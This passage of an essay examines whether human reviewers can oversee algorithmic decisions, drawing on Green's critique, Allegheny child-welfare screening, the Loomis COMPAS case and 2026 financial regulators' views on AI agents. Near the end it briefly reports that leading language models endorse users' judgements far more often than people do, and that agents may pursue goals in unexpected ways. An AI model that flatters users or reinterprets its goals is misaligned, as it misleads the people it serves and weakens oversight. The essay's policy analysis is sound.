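The study measured staff against the corrected score, not against what happened to each child. It therefore shows that people can make up for bad data when they can see the right data elsewhere, as a loan officer with a payslip can. It is weaker evidence that they can spot the errors a model makes when it is working as intended. Some scores also changed on recalculation because information about the adults had changed since the call, which makes the comparison slightly less precise.

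The staff reduced the fault's effects but apparently didn't identify it. The researchers could tell which overrides were justified only because they had the model and could recalculate its scores, so even this evidence for trusting reviewers depended on examining the model.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasise an official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most research shows people cannot provide the protection that any of these policies promise.

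Green accepts that the Allegheny staff overrode many errors, but treats them as an exception. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green also sees a contradiction when an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, a task that can be harder than making their own.

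That contradiction is less serious than it sounds. A hotline worker may predict worse than the tool on average and still know that a particular family has a long history with child welfare that the software has not recorded. Reviewers reduce errors if more than half of their overrides are right, whether or not they would outperform the model on their own. Green's objection is much stronger when the reviewer has only the information the model used. But most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the score despite having additional information, so extra information does not guarantee better decisions.

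Green also objects that the presence of reviewers makes a bad tool look safe, and this objection would apply even if they did better. Austria's employment service promoted an algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise. When people criticised it, the service called it only a "second opinion" that staff would review. Green argues that if officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

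This seems right for faults that an agency can repair. A county that knows its software is entering false zeros should fix the software instead of hoping that staff notice them. But Green goes too far in applying the same argument to algorithms that leave out something essential to the decision. No score based on public records can include what a caller said five minutes ago. The score may still be useful for part of the decision if someone considers the rest.

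### Who takes the blame

Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. Green reports that all three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, so detectives using it would have had to reject 24 of every 25 matches.

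Green draws here on Elish, who argued in 2019 that people tend to blame the nearest human operator when a complex system fails, even if that person had little control over it. Elish called this operator a "moral crumple zone" because the operator takes the blame and so protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver.

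Operators are sometimes at fault. Green accepts that the Detroit officers could have investigated more thoroughly, and reviewers who could never be blamed would have little reason to check anything. But disciplining two officers does not change the tool the next detective will use. Investigators who stop at the reviewer can miss a manager who allowed 90 seconds for a 12-minute job, or a supplier who knew about a fault and did not disclose it. Human review can therefore weaken oversight, even when the reviewer is competent, if it becomes a reason not to investigate anyone else.

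### Making agencies prove their case first

Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before adopting it. They would first rule out unacceptable uses, which in Green's view include police facial recognition. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how far it can be trusted and how much the decision needs individual judgement.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
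|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm makes most or all decisions | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

To count as trustworthy, an algorithm would have to pass rigorous tests, and outsiders would need access to its code, training data and development process. If people will use it to make decisions, the agency would also have to show that they decide better with it. Developers would test this first on members of the public, then on the professionals who will use the algorithm, and the agency would keep monitoring those professionals afterwards. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Green models this approval on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires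 city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

This would require the agency to examine both the model and the reviewers and show that they work well together, which is close to the opposite of examining the model less because a person is involved.

Good enough evidence is hard to get. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that hotline staff might treat a hypothetical call in a laboratory differently from a real report of abuse. Field trials avoid that problem but can take years, and Dane County's would have needed about 40 years to detect a small improvement reliably. If agencies must prove a benefit first, some will reject tools that would have helped a little, but if they may use a tool until someone proves harm, some will keep tools that do a little damage. Green puts the burden of proof on the agency because most existing evidence on human oversight is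 discouraging. That is reasonable for a tool that could send someone to prison, but officials who decide without an algorithm also make mistakes and rarely have to pass a similar test.

### What Loomis could challenge

The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced a similar choice in the Loomis case and relied heavily on the judge. Loomis's lawyer argued in a reply brief (Rosenberg, 2016) that COMPAS's secrecy prevented defendants from challenging its scientific validity. The court held that judges could consider the score within certain limits without violating due process. It accepted the use of the score in Loomis's case because the sentencing judge had independent reasons for ruling out probation.

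Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* reports that officials must warn judges that COMPAS is proprietary, that nobody has validated it in Wisconsin, and that studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates Black offenders as high risk. Judges may use the score when considering diversion or probation conditions, but not to lengthen or shorten a sentence. The court also cautioned, according to Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, that judges who don't understand the tool's limitations could violate due process in future cases.

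The judge's discretion matters to this reasoning because someone has to consider the defendant as an individual. As the court explained in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, COMPAS compares a defendant with a group of similar people and does not predict what that individual will do.

There is a good argument for the court's position. Defendants have never been able to see exactly how much weight a judge gives each past conviction. Loomis could check the information that went into COMPAS, argue that the judge should disregard the result, and appeal against the judge's reasons. If his sentence really would have been the same without the score, COMPAS's secret weights did not harm him.

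Green replies that the court's reasoning is circular. If a score can't change any sentences, there is no reason to use it, but if it is meant to improve sentencing, it must change some of them. Green also doubts that judges can limit a score's influence just because a court tells them to. The first point is weaker for probation conditions, which the court allowed the score to affect. But for those decisions the judge can't say the score made no difference, so the defendant has a stronger reason to see how it works.

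The warnings don't solve this problem. A judge who learns that nobody has validated COMPAS in Wisconsin still doesn't know whether to treat a score of eight as a six or a nine. Justice Abrahamson, who joined the ruling in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, wrote separately that judges who consider such tools must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. She also regarded the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS as a significant problem in the case. A written explanation would help an appeals court review how the judge used the score, but it would not reveal a mistake inside COMPAS.

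### Whether good results answer the objection

If a trial showed that judges made 150 errors in every 1,000 cases without COMPAS and 100 with it, that would be a strong argument for using the tool. But it would not help a defendant whose score was eight instead of five because a programmer had entered one weight incorrectly. Because the weights are secret, he could not find the error. The error might not have mattered if the judge had other reasons for the sentence, but the defendant could not establish that either.

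Disclosure has limits too. Few defendants can pay an expert to examine a formula, and publishing the PSA's points did not lead to detectably better bail decisions in Dane County. A defendant might learn exactly how the tool works and still have no grounds for complaint. But an error in a widely used formula can affect thousands of people, so one defendant's expert could help many others. A comparable error in a judge's private reasoning is much harder to find.

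The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017. That year the Kansas Court of Appeals ruled in *State v. Walls* that a trial court had violated due process by refusing to show a defendant the details of the risk assessment it used to set his probation conditions. Loomis had already seen his own assessment answers, and he would not necessarily have obtained the weights under that ruling.

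Idaho's legislature went further in 2019 with a law on pretrial risk assessment tools. Developers must open the records and data behind these tools to public inspection, and defendants can see the calculations behind their own scores. Developers can't use trade secrecy to block disclosure in a criminal case. The law doesn't cover sentencing, but it applies to bail even though a judge makes the final decision.

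The EU Court of Justice compromised in the Dun & Bradstreet case by letting a regulator or court examine trade secrets that the customer may not see. That judgment was about fully automated decisions, but a criminal court could use the same procedure. It could appoint an expert to check the weights and report any error to both sides, while keeping the formula from the developer's competitors.

### Regulators' doubts in 2026

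Financial regulators have also begun to question human review, mainly because of AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) cites a survey in which 52 per cent of financial firms reported using agents, though more than half of these were still running pilots.

In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a central banking conference that it was "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for everything AI agents do, according to Seers (2026). The Bank was considering other safeguards, such as switches that could limit or stop trading across a market if faulty models caused a meltdown. In the same speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that the length of software task AI could complete had been doubling about every four months in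 2024, compared with every seven months in 2019. Reviewers may therefore have to check longer pieces of work.

A month earlier, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that officials from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, thought it more important to keep someone accountable for the whole process than to check individual outputs.

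Banks and insurers have also raised doubts about model transparency. The Bank of England (2026) summarised three meetings with firms. Some representatives thought AI agents were challenging the idea of a human in the loop. Several called it impractical to understand the inner workings of increasingly complex models, and wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. These firms would benefit from lighter duties to explain their models, so their view needs independent support. But it shows that an overseer who stops relying on human review can test what the whole system does instead of examining the model's inner workings.

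The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (consultation draft, June 2026) calls human oversight meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It lists forms of oversight ranging from approving every decision to letting customers appeal, and suggests investigating staff who always approve an agent's recommendations. Where a model performs poorly, the Board accepts closer human oversight as compensation, but says this may often be a temporary measure until the firm fixes the underlying problem. This supports a limited version of Rehill and Biddle's claim, in which human review gives the firm time to repair the model.

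In its final guidance, published in October, the Board asks for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and clear rules on when an agent must seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The Board also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and instead warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

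These officials worry mostly about speed and volume, because an agent might make 10,000 payments before anyone finishes reading about the first. Their doubts are therefore a poor reason to dismiss review by a judge who considers one defendant at a time, or by a loan officer who has half an hour for each borrower.

### The people around the reviewer

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, suggests that researchers have focused too much on the relationship between one person and one machine. She argues that a reviewer's expertise depends on relationships with colleagues, with the system's developers and with the people affected by its decisions. A confident-looking risk score may discourage a professional from asking a colleague for a second opinion. Chatbots could make this worse. In one study she cites, leading language models endorsed users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people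 did.

Banks offers a theory and has not tested whether stronger relationships lead to better decisions. The Allegheny case shows why the idea may be worth testing. Many workers seem to have noticed that individual scores were too low, but nobody appears to have connected those cases while the fault was still active. If staff had met the developers every month to compare puzzling overrides, they might have found the false zeros sooner. A researcher could introduce these meetings for half of a county's teams and measure how quickly each half reports planted faults.

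### What more evidence could settle

Green disagrees with De-Arteaga and colleagues less than their titles suggest. Green would let people and algorithms work together where tests show that it helps, and De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that human review does not always improve decisions. They still disagree, largely about how often human review helps and under what conditions. More studies in which the errors are known could narrow this disagreement.

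Loomis's objection would remain even if human review were reliable. Suppose planted cases showed that Wisconsin judges caught 95 per cent of COMPAS's mistakes. Green's first objection would no longer apply to those judges, but a defendant affected by a mistake they missed still could not prove it without access to the tool. Someone who thinks the state owes defendants only a reliable procedure may accept that result, but someone who thinks it owes each defendant a chance to challenge the evidence would reject it even if judges caught 99 per cent of mistakes.

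Some of Green's objections also have little to do with errors. People who oppose facial recognition because it expands police surveillance will not feel reassured if officers learn to reject every false match. More accurate surveillance may worry them more, and they would want their city council to decide whether the police should use the technology at all.
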